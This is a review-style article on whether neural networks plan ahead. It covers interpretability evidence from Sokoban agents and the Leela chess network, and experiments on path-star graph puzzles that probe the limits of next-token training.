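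Extra computing time should help a network that builds a plan in stages, but not one whose rules map the board directly to a move. This test works best on recurrent networks, which can process the same position repeatedly. Better play with more time would not prove that the network is planning, since repeated passes could also let some heuristics offset errors from others. Researchers also have to check that the extra passes improve a representation of the network's future moves.

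Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, meet these tests better than any of the cases above. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read the routes along which a recurrent network would later push its boxes. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute before moving. It also formed routes in unfamiliar levels, including some where walls appeared during play. Changing its internal route made it walk a longer path in 90–99% of trials, compared with about 30% for random changes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. It extends routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle,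 a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. Erasing the stored routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing other stored information. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it could solve a 40-by-40 level after the weights that extend routes were strengthened. Each extension is a local rule, but together they build and revise a sequence of future moves, which a list of board patterns would not explain. The design makes this easier to learn because the network applies the same weights to every square and runs them repeatedly, while OthelloGPT has to learn rules for particular squares and passes through its eight layers only once per move.

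## How far a chess network looks ahead

Leela's network has to choose a move in a single pass through 15 layers, while the Sokoban networks can run their layers repeatedly to extend and revise a route. Leela's network still plays well without its search program. On the chess website Lichess, an account that used a slightly smaller version of the network without search reached a rating above 2600, which is far above most amateurs' ratings but below those of the best human players.

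Looking ahead could help the network do well in training. As Jenner and colleagues explain, it learned from the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run, so it had to match in one pass what a program finds by exploring many continuations. It could do this by following some continuations internally or by storing a vast number of patterns that tend to go with good moves.

### Choosing the puzzles

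Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They count each player's turn as one move, so move 1 is the network's choice, move 2 is the opponent's reply, and move 3 is the network's next turn. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, move 1 is the knight's move to g6, move 2 is the pawn's capture, and move 3 is the rook's checkmate on h4.

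Little Demon 2, the weaker network they used to exclude easy puzzles, has 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave any of the winning side's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. Little Demon 2 also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was only one likely line of play to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty.

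This filter changed the type of puzzle as well as the difficulty. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, moves 1 and 2 end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The filter removed only puzzles that a tiny network, Little Demon 2, can solve with its heuristics. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could have stored many patterns that Little Demon 2 lacks.

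### Evidence from squares, attention heads and a probe

Leela keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares and scores a move using only the final vectors of the squares where the move starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would also store information about a future move in the vectors of that move's squares.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change had to cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% while barely affecting Little Demon 2, so that it spoiled the tactic without altering anything obvious. They then replaced the vector of one square, at one layer, with its counterpart from the altered board.

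The researchers measured the damage in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where move 3 ends reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square mattered most in early layers and the square where move 1 ends mattered most in late ones, as one would expect from the network's design. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds at layer 10 by only 0.55 on average. In the knight puzzle, the important information moves from the altered square, h6, to h4 and then to g6.

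Attention heads have to carry information from one square to another. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12's table was the one that brings information from the end square of move 3 to the end square of move 1. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

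The team identified 78 other heads, out of 360, in which squares mainly exchange information with squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. For puzzles whose best line continues beyond move 3, they stopped the heads matching the piece that makes move 3 from carrying information away from the square where it lands. If a rook was going to land there, for example, they cut the rook heads' connections from that square, except the one to the rook's starting square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting connections in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

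Finally, the team trained a probe to find the square where move 3 ends. The probe starts from the square where move 1 ends, t₁, and gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here h_y is the vector of square y after a given layer, and the probe learns U, V and c. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, its prediction was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. This is a weak baseline, though, and a probe on a network that only recognised familiar tactics could also beat it.

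The intervention results are harder to explain away than the probe results, but the effects were generally much weaker in the 17% of puzzles where moves 1 and 2 end on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the single L12H12 weight did less damage than zeroing all the others, the reverse of the main result. L12H12 therefore looks more like a mechanism specific to sacrifices than a general one for using future moves to choose the current move.

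Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied unusually complex positions, followed only one line of play and cannot describe the algorithm. Jenner described further gaps to Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a December 2024 podcast interview. The team would have liked to find a search tree, but settled for the broader claim that the network represents its likely future moves and uses them. They could not tell whether the network starts from a desirable checkmate and prepares for it, or considers possible moves and judges each by what could follow. Some puzzles showed no effect. Subtracting the direction found by the probe often harmed the network's play, but random changes did similar harm. The team also had no result in which adding such a direction made the network choose a different move.

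### The same evidence read as pattern recognition

In September 2024, p.b., a user of the online forum LessWrong, responded in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that all of these results fit a network that has learned multi-move patterns, which include conditions about where pieces could go next. A stored pattern for the knight sacrifice, for example, would depend on whether a rook can reach h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it too.

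For p.b., what distinguishes an algorithm from such patterns is that it can handle combinations it has never met.

To separate the two, p.b. used a second output of Leela's network, its estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The estimated chance of winning should be high if the network chooses a sacrifice because it has followed the line to checkmate, but could stay low if it does so because the position looks right.

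The test used composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and usually have a well-hidden solution. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, then removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Of the valid problems, 1,895 had only one winning move, and in 1,274 of these White could force checkmate in fewer than ten moves.

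Leela's preferred move was correct in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. But its average estimate of White's winning chances was only about 40% on the checkmates it solved, however long they took, and about 30% on those it missed. It also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, although longer ones are harder for a person or program working through the moves. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to zero even on problems Leela solved.

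So Leela often picks the winning move in such problems without calculating that the move wins. p.b. accepted that the network might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but believed that deliberate calculation could not account for much of its skill.

Jenner replied that many of the problems were probably too hard for the network. The right first move may look natural, so Leela can play it without noticing the tactic. He and his colleagues had used Little Demon 2 to exclude such cases. He predicted that their experiments would show smaller effects on p.b.'s problems, that Little Demon 2 would give the correct first moves a noticeable probability, and that Leela would often go wrong later in the line. He thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but he didn't think such unusual problems could rule out a larger role. p.b.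 answered that filtering with a weaker network would have led to the opposite complaint, that the test selects problems networks are bad at.

In the published paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions but measured the estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of the correct move, and got similar results. On their puzzles, then, the estimate does depend on information at the square where move 3 ends. Jenner also described to Filan an unpublished trial on a few positions with two moves that each began a checkmate. Interfering with one move left the estimate high, but interfering with both lowered it. p.b.'s problems therefore don't represent every position. A low final estimate also doesn't rule out look-ahead earlier in the pass, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network can solve a puzzle in its middle layers and then lose the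 solution.

The finding about length seems to depend on the problems too. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, on Lichess puzzles that end in checkmate. Its accuracy fell steadily with length:

| Checkmate in | Accuracy of BT4 without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
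| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

Look-ahead with a limited range would produce this result, and p.b. had already suggested that composed problems might behave differently because short ones tend to have more surprising first moves. But long combinations are also less familiar, so a network that relied on patterns could show the same decline. A checkmate in five takes nine moves in Jenner's count. No experiment has detected look-ahead over that distance, so BT4 probably finds the start of many of these lines without following them to the end.

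### The fifth and seventh moves

In 2025, Diogo Cruz used the same network as Jenner's team to measure more directly how far it looks ahead. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* sorts puzzles by whether successive moves end on the same square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because moves 1 and 2 end on one square and move 3 on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves end on different squares.

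The importance of move 5 depended heavily on this pattern. Patching its destination square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a weaker one in 11234 puzzles and hardly any in 11233 puzzles. In 11223 puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that the player moved on move 3, and the player then moves elsewhere. In 11233 puzzles, the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved on move 4. The same order held for move 3 and, less clearly, for move 7.

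By move 7, the effects were small. In one group of puzzles, a probe for the square where move 7 ends did only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network, and Cruz judges this to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Only about 2,200 of these puzzles were available, even though Cruz had loosened the filter by letting the weaker network give the correct first move a probability of up to 20% and by no longer requiring an obvious reply from the opponent.

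Some of the network's attention heads seem to work at several distances. L12H12 brings information from the square of move 5 or move 7 to the squares of earlier moves when the last three moves follow the same pattern as in a 112 puzzle. Separate rules for separate tactics would be unlikely to share a head in this way, so this is some of the better evidence for a general procedure. However, in 12334 puzzles, Cruz expected the head to draw mainly on move 5, but it drew on move 3. L12H12 also matters more for lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more for other lines.

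Probes could predict the destination squares of the opponent's moves, 2 and 4, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect unless the player's moves also used them. This is puzzling because a network that worked through a line of play would need the opponent's replies. In the knight puzzle, for example, the rook can give checkmate only because the opponent's pawn has made a capture that opens the rook's path to the king.

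Jenner and colleagues had already noticed the missing effect for move 2 and suggested two explanations. The reply may be so obvious that a small change to the board doesn't affect it, or suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make move 1 look any worse. Both explanations are plausible because their filter selected obvious replies. The null result therefore comes from a test that may be unable to detect the opponent's moves.

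### Two lines at once

Cruz also looked for signs that the network searches by comparing lines. The test required puzzles with two likely first moves, each leading to a different and fairly certain continuation, with no checkmate and no overlap between the important squares. About 600 of the more than four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the square of move 3 in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

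This suggests that the network represents future moves from both lines, but not that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that makes one candidate less likely makes the others more likely, even if the network evaluates each in isolation. The groups of puzzles were also small, with 36 to 111 in each. Cruz also constructed positions with two different checkmates in two. The network sometimes chose neither, even in fairly simple cases, which is hard to reconcile with a reliable search of even three moves.

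### Why "seven moves ahead" overstates the result

According to the paper's summary, the network processes information about board states up to seven moves ahead. This count treats each side's turn as a separate move, whereas chess players usually count a turn by each side as one move. Move 7 is the player's fourth turn, counting the one the network is choosing now, so the furthest effect concerns the player's third turn after the present one.

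Cruz also tested individual squares, which are only a small part of a board state. To represent the position before move 7, a network would have to encode where every relevant piece stands after six moves, including three by the opponent. No experiment has shown that a network does this. The patching shows only that the first move is affected by information at a particular square, where the player's piece will later land if both sides play well.

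Move 7 is the furthest move for which there is evidence of look-ahead. The effect there is faint and comes from selected puzzles that Leela solves. Evidence for move 3 is much stronger, and evidence for move 5 is good in some types of position. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### Tracing a whole decision

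Lin and colleagues tried to follow BT4's computation from the board to the chosen move. They replaced its feed-forward blocks with transcoders and its attention layers with a similar sparse substitute. They then looked for the features whose removal most changed the probability of a given move, and traced how those features affected one another.

In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. Switching off a feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes White's position seem secure, which biases the network towards cautious moves.

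BT4's choice also depended on relevant facts. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if a rook were guarding the pawn there, the probability of the queen capture fell to 9.3%. But a procedure that tried the capture and checked whether the king could escape would find the checkmate with or without a pawn on g2. BT4 appears to have added up considerations for and against each move, as a bag of heuristics would. It must rarely fail this way, since its accuracy on checkmates in one is 99.6%.

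Lin and colleagues also traced a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4, the same tactic as in Jenner's example. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and late in the network they influenced the features on g6. This supports the original account with a different method and a stronger network. However, it is a single case, and a network checking for a multi-move pattern would need the rook features just as much.

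A broader measurement compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features, and only 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. The small overlap fits a network that examines several lines side by side, but it fits equally well if separate patterns each support their own move. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how many of the features represent future moves.

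### Boards unlike any in training

Unfamiliar positions are harder to handle with stored patterns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a different network on several kinds of them. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as one where White has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

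The network did nearly as well on puzzles of this excluded kind as on ordinary ones. It chose Stockfish's preferred move in 67.7% of them, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles, and completed the whole solution in 54.7%, compared with 58.8%. It therefore did not depend on having seen similar whole boards. Local patterns could still explain the result, because an extra queen may not change the part of the board where the tactic happens.

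Nearly all the network's moves on these puzzles were legal. The four illegal ones all moved a pinned piece, which cannot legally move away because it shields its own king from attack. To avoid this error, the network has to take account of the position after its move. A pinned piece appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the network usually managed this very short form of look-ahead, or had learned a good rule for pinned pieces.

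On more extreme boards, with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.8% were among Stockfish's top ten. This comparison may be too harsh, since many moves could be winning on such a board. Still, the network had learned how knights move far better than how to play well with so many of them.

Complete games of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, avoid that difficulty. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth of six in Chess960. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, so the drop suggests the network relies partly on familiar openings and structures. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network came last against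 a version of Stockfish adapted to the game, winning 76 of its 500 games.

These results are better explained by rules that combine flexibly than by memorised positions, but they provide little evidence about look-ahead in Leela. Mészáros and colleagues measured only the moves their network played, not the computation that produced them. Their network was also much weaker than Leela, with a Lichess rating of about 1550.

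### Which arguments hold up

Much of the disagreement between Jenner and p.b. is about what to call the same mechanism. Jenner's team defines look-ahead broadly, so a multi-move pattern can count if it represents a particular rook move to h4 and this helps select the sacrifice. p.b. was arguing against the stronger claim that Leela has a general procedure for going through possible outcomes. Jenner places Leela somewhere between a look-up table and a brute-force search, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

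There is good evidence for Jenner's central premise, that information about a later move affects the present choice, in sacrifices with nearly forced replies. The effects are large and specific, and they appear in both the choice of move and the estimated chance of winning. His team's reason for discounting heuristics is weaker. Little Demon 2's failure on a puzzle shows that a very small network's heuristics cannot solve it, but a much larger network could have learned a richer pattern. Nobody has yet shown that Leela compares lines of play before choosing one.

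p.b.'s premise that patterns could produce the patching results also survives, but the patterns would have to be fairly general. They would need to share heads that follow the movement of each type of piece, and to reuse L12H12 for moves at different distances. The more machinery they share, the closer they come to a procedure that applies to unfamiliar combinations. The claim that calculation cannot explain a substantial part of Leela's skill goes further than 1,895 composed problems can support.

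The low winning estimates are strong evidence that the network doesn't calculate all the way to a distant checkmate. But a network that looks only three or five moves ahead would never reach the end of a checkmate in six, so its estimate should be low even if look-ahead helped it choose the first move. The short problems are harder to reconcile with Jenner's findings. A checkmate in two takes three moves by his count, which is within the distance his team reported, yet the estimate was no higher for short checkmates than for long ones.

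His explanation is that Leela plays the right first move in such problems without detecting the tactic. To test this, one could patch the square where move 3 ends, using the mate-in-two problems that Leela solved. If the patch had little effect, Leela would be choosing those moves by their appearance, as Jenner suspects. A large effect would mean that the network uses the square of the mating move without detecting that the move is checkmate, which is closer to p.b.'s multi-move patterns than to following a line to its end.

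## Path-star graphs: why models fail to choose the right path

In chess it is hard to separate look-ahead from pattern recognition, because most positions contain patterns that a large network could have stored. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle without such patterns. It consists of randomly numbered points joined by lines, so a good first step looks no different from a bad one. A person can solve a small example in seconds, but the language models they trained on it in the usual way did no better than guessing.

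### A puzzle with one real choice

A path-star graph has a start node with D arms of equal length leading away from it. The model reads the graph's edges in random order, each written as a pair of neighbouring nodes with the one nearer the start first. It also reads the numbers that identify the start node and a target node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms of four nodes each, counting the start:

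2→7, 5→10, 4→9, 8→2, 1→3, 4→5, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1

The start is 4 and the target is 7. Edges lead from node 4 to 8, 5 and 9, and nothing in those edges shows which one begins the path to 7. It is easier to work back from the target. The only edge into 7 comes from 2, and the only edge into 2 comes from 8, which is next to the start. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

Only the first step requires a choice, because a single edge leaves 8 and a single edge leaves 2. A model that picks one of the start's neighbours at random and then follows the edges will write the correct path one time in three, or one time in D for a graph with D arms. To do better, it has to work out from 7 that the path goes through 2 and 8 before it writes either, because it must write 8 first.

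### The Clever Hans cheat

Language models normally train with teacher forcing, which means they predict each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens rather than their own output. In the example, the model practises predicting 8 after "4", 2 after "4, 8" and 7 after "4, 8, 2". It can make the last two predictions without using the target. To predict 2, for instance, it can find the edge that starts with 8 and copy its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

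They explain the failure in two stages. First, the model learns the cheat quickly because it is simple, and then predicts the later nodes with almost no error. Second, this removes the errors at later positions that normally train a transformer to prepare at earlier ones, so the only useful training signal left comes from the first node after the start.

The network can learn little from that single signal. To find the first node, it has to chain several lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the answer no better than a guess. Suppose the network could learn any of ten operations for each lookup, such as copying the token one, two or three places before a given node in the list. Four lookups then have 10,000 possible combinations. Only one works and the rest are about equally bad, so small adjustments to the weights bring no gradual improvement. The number of combinations grows exponentially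 with the length of the arm. This estimate assumes that the network has no tendency to repeat the same operation for every lookup. If it always did so, there would be only ten combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their argument as conceptual and empirical, without a formal proof.

### Testing the explanation

They trained three models: a small transformer from scratch, GPT-2 Large (a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text), and Mamba, a recurrent network. Each model learned from 200,000 graphs of a single shape. On new graphs of the same shape, all three performed close to chance, or worse than chance when the graphs had 20 arms.

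Bachmann and Nagarajan checked whether the models used the cheat by supplying a random neighbour of the start as the first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models then followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

Three changes to the training helped locate the cause. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node. In the second, called "teacherless" training, dummy tokens replaced the answer in the input, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph and could not look up the next node from the previous one. The third kept teacher forcing but had the model predict the path in reverse, from target to start, which makes every step a single lookup. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy.

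| Arms, and nodes per arm | Chance | Standard training | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

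The model failed on the first node even when there were no later nodes to predict, so the cheat harms learning indirectly, by removing the training signal the model needs to learn that node. The teacherless results fit this explanation, because GPT-2 Large could learn the first node when the rest of the path still provided a signal. The model learned the path backwards from the target.

Teacherless training is an unreliable remedy, though. The small transformer succeeded only on graphs with two arms of five nodes each, and Mamba never succeeded. Most of the models that scored zero could not fit even their training examples.

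Bachmann and Nagarajan also ruled out a more familiar explanation, that small errors accumulate as a model writes. For example, an error rate of 1% per token would make about 87% of 200-token answers wrong. But when they supplied the correct first node, the small transformer completed the path almost perfectly, even on arms of 40 nodes, so the mistake happens at the first choice.

### Failing to express, to learn or to use a solution

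A network could fail at that choice because no setting of its weights solves the puzzle, because training doesn't find such a setting, or because the network identifies the correct arm internally but doesn't use that information when it writes the first node.

Mathematical constructions rule out the first reason when a transformer has enough layers. Frydenlund wrote solutions in RASP, a programming language whose programs correspond to transformer layers. One works in a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each position can read only earlier ones. The simplest solutions follow one edge at a time and need more layers for longer arms. In a more complicated solution, the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length.

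Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k layers can check whether a target lies within 2^(k−3) steps of each node it might choose. Five layers can therefore check four steps, and on an arm of five nodes, the node the model should choose is only three steps from the target. Their construction lets every position read every other, so it doesn't apply directly to decoder-only models. The proof also doesn't show that training will find suitable weights. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses star graphs to investigate how many steps trained models manage.

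Chance-level accuracy can't distinguish between the other two reasons, because a probe might still find the correct arm in the activations of a model that guesses. Frydenlund (2025) provides some indirect evidence in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, where he trained models to list the first and last node of every arm before answering. They learned which nodes came first and which came last, but rarely learned to match them, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the puzzle. In the failed runs, the models could not connect the two ends of an arm even when they had to write the connection down, which suggests a failure to learn.

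### Small changes that make the puzzle learnable

If teacher forcing itself caused the failure, the failure should persist when other details of the puzzle change. Frydenlund first reproduced the failure with 2 million graphs and 11 training runs for each setting. He then trained a larger transformer, without the left-to-right restriction, on the same graphs with different targets. It succeeded consistently, solving graphs with two to five arms in 91% to 100% of runs.

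His decoder-only models succeeded only when he shuffled whole arms instead of single edges. When he also placed the question before the graph, every run solved the puzzle. But this version has an easy shortcut, because the first node is always the same number of places before the target in the list.

In 2025, Frydenlund made the original puzzle learnable for decoder-only models with eight layers. He first confirmed that they still failed without help, even on a graph of nine nodes and with 100 million freshly generated examples. Each of three changes led to success on small graphs: hiding or replacing some of the answer nodes in the input during training, mixing arms of different lengths, and training on branching trees before testing on path-stars.

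The most informative change was to make the target a random node of the arm, instead of always the last one. In the example above, a target of 8 is already the first node. A target of 2 requires one lookup to find the first node, and a target of 7 requires two. The model can therefore learn the chain one link at a time. The Clever Hans cheat is still fully available in this version, so the cheat alone doesn't prevent learning. According to Frydenlund, the original puzzle is hard because its training data contains no easier versions of it.

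A null result can also depend on how many times researchers repeat the training. Hu and colleagues had tried random targets and reported that models still could not learn the puzzle. When Frydenlund repeated the experiment in conditions close to the original ones, 3 of 20 runs succeeded. A team that ran it once or twice would most likely have seen only failures.

All of these changes helped less as he added or lengthened arms, and he tested at most five arms and 15 nodes per arm. Models have similar trouble with other graphs. According to Frydenlund, Saparov and colleagues found in 2025 that transformers could learn to search more varied graphs but failed on larger ones. Letting the models write out the search did not solve the problem.

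Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, kept the same puzzle but changed which tokens counted toward the training loss. Earlier experiments had trained models to predict only the answer. Trainin and colleagues trained a 21.5-million-parameter decoder-only transformer to predict the edge list as well, much as ordinary language-model training covers every token of a text. With up to 50 million different graphs, 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used, the model exceeded 95% accuracy on most graph shapes, but it failed when trained to predict only the answer.

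Accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. The first came when the model learned to follow single edges, which is the Clever Hans cheat, and the second when it learned to choose the right arm. The cheat was a step toward the solution, although Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected it to keep models from learning the solution. Larger models reached the second jump sooner. It isn't clear why predicting the edge list helps so much, since most of the list is random. Trainin and colleagues suggest that it pushes the model to represent the graph's structure.

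### Predicting more than the next token

Other researchers changed the training objective. In multi-token prediction, a model has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead during training, but it still writes one token at a time after training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained a 16-million-parameter transformer on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, its accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training it to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

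Huang and colleagues also worked out what the model learns in a much simpler case, a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with arms of three nodes. The first layer attends to the target, and the second finds the node before it. The extra prediction makes this method easier to learn because it trains the first layer separately. The researchers observed similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes. That model traces the path backwards in its activations before writing the first node, which is the computation the puzzle was designed to require.

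Huang and colleagues then tried binary trees, in which every node on the way to the target has two branches. Looking up the next edge no longer gives the answer, so the model can't use the Clever Hans cheat. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, though multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cheat, because a tree also contains easy choices close to the target, and Frydenlund's results suggest that easy choices help by themselves.

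The number of extra tokens a model needs to predict seems to depend on the setup. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that predicted four tokens at once still failed on graphs with five arms of five nodes. The only perfect score came from a model that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models that also learned to predict their own next internal state scored close to 100% on every graph shape tested.

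The benefit extends to at least one harder problem. In 3-SAT, a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, and an early value can make a later condition impossible to meet. Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% by training the model to predict seven tokens instead of only the next one. On Countdown, where the model has to find a calculation that reaches a given number, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

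### Graphs stored in the weights

In the examples so far, each prompt contained a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to memorise the edges of a single enormous graph. The prompt then contained only the node at the end of an arm, and the model had to give the path from the centre to that node. The team trained it on the paths for 75% of the arms and tested it on the rest, for which it had seen every edge but never the whole path.

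Standard next-token training worked on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100%. It worked even when the model was trained to predict only the first node, a task GPT-2 Large could not learn when the graph was in the prompt. This should have been very hard by Bachmann and Nagarajan's reasoning, because some arms required a chain of up to ten lookups.

The model seems to avoid the chain. Each node has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the embeddings of the first and last nodes of an arm had moved close together. To choose the first node, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is closest to the target's. This arrangement appeared even when the model had learned only single edges. When the team froze the embeddings, the model failed.

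The model succeeds here without planning, because it learned during training which nodes belong together and can find the first step with a simple comparison instead of following the path. The result weakens the claim that next-token training can't produce the right first step, but provides no evidence that it produces look-ahead. It also shows that a model can answer correctly about a familiar world, such as a well-known road network, without planning a route.

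### Writing the path down

Some models solve the puzzle by writing the path in an easier order. Diffusion language models start with an answer made of masked tokens and fill it in over many passes, not necessarily from left to right. Trainin and colleagues found that such models filled in the path from the target back to the start, so each step required a single lookup. The diffusion models needed far fewer examples than left-to-right models, and their advantage grew with graph size. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports nearly perfect accuracy for diffusion models on graphs with five arms of five nodes, where a left-to-right model stayed at 20%. In some training runs, however, the diffusion model never learned the backward order.

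The diffusion model's advantage disappeared when Trainin and colleagues asked for only the first node, which left the model no positions for writing the others. It then needed about as many examples as the left-to-right model. It was also less accurate when it filled in several nodes at once. On graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, it placed more than 99.9% of nodes correctly when it filled in one at a time, but 76% when it filled in four at a time. Trainin and colleagues conclude that these models found an efficient shortcut and did not learn to look ahead.

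Models that write out their reasoning can also search in that text. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 1.5B on graphs with ten arms of ten nodes. The model never found a correct path by chance, so it never received a reward to learn from. It scored zero with all four training methods, including three designed for rare rewards.

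Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five arms of five nodes solved the problem. Other easy graphs did not help. When the added graphs had two arms of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, and when they had five arms of two nodes, it learned to look up a single edge. As in Frydenlund's experiments, the easier examples had to require the same skill as the hard ones.

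Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out a depth-first search by predicting the next token. The model follows one branch to its end, returns to the last junction and tries another. After training on relabelled copies of one small graph, it generalises to every graph with the same number of nodes. The proof assumes carefully chosen training data and a first layer that is already in place. On a path-star graph, this model would write out one arm after another until it reached the right one, so it wouldn't have to know the right arm in advance.

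### Does next-token training prevent planning?

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can fail on tasks where a later token has to be settled before an earlier one. They don't claim that next-token training can't yield planning in general. They conjecture that the problem affects creative writing, and give the example of a story in which a friend turns traitor and later proves to have been a double agent. The author has to decide on the secret before writing the betrayal. But a model in training is given the betrayal first and can predict the revelation from it, so it may never learn that the author decided on the secret first. It would then write arbitrary twists and make up explanations for them afterward.

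They did not test this on stories, or on any model larger than GPT-2 Large, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. Their only experiment outside graphs was on three-digit addition, where models learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training.

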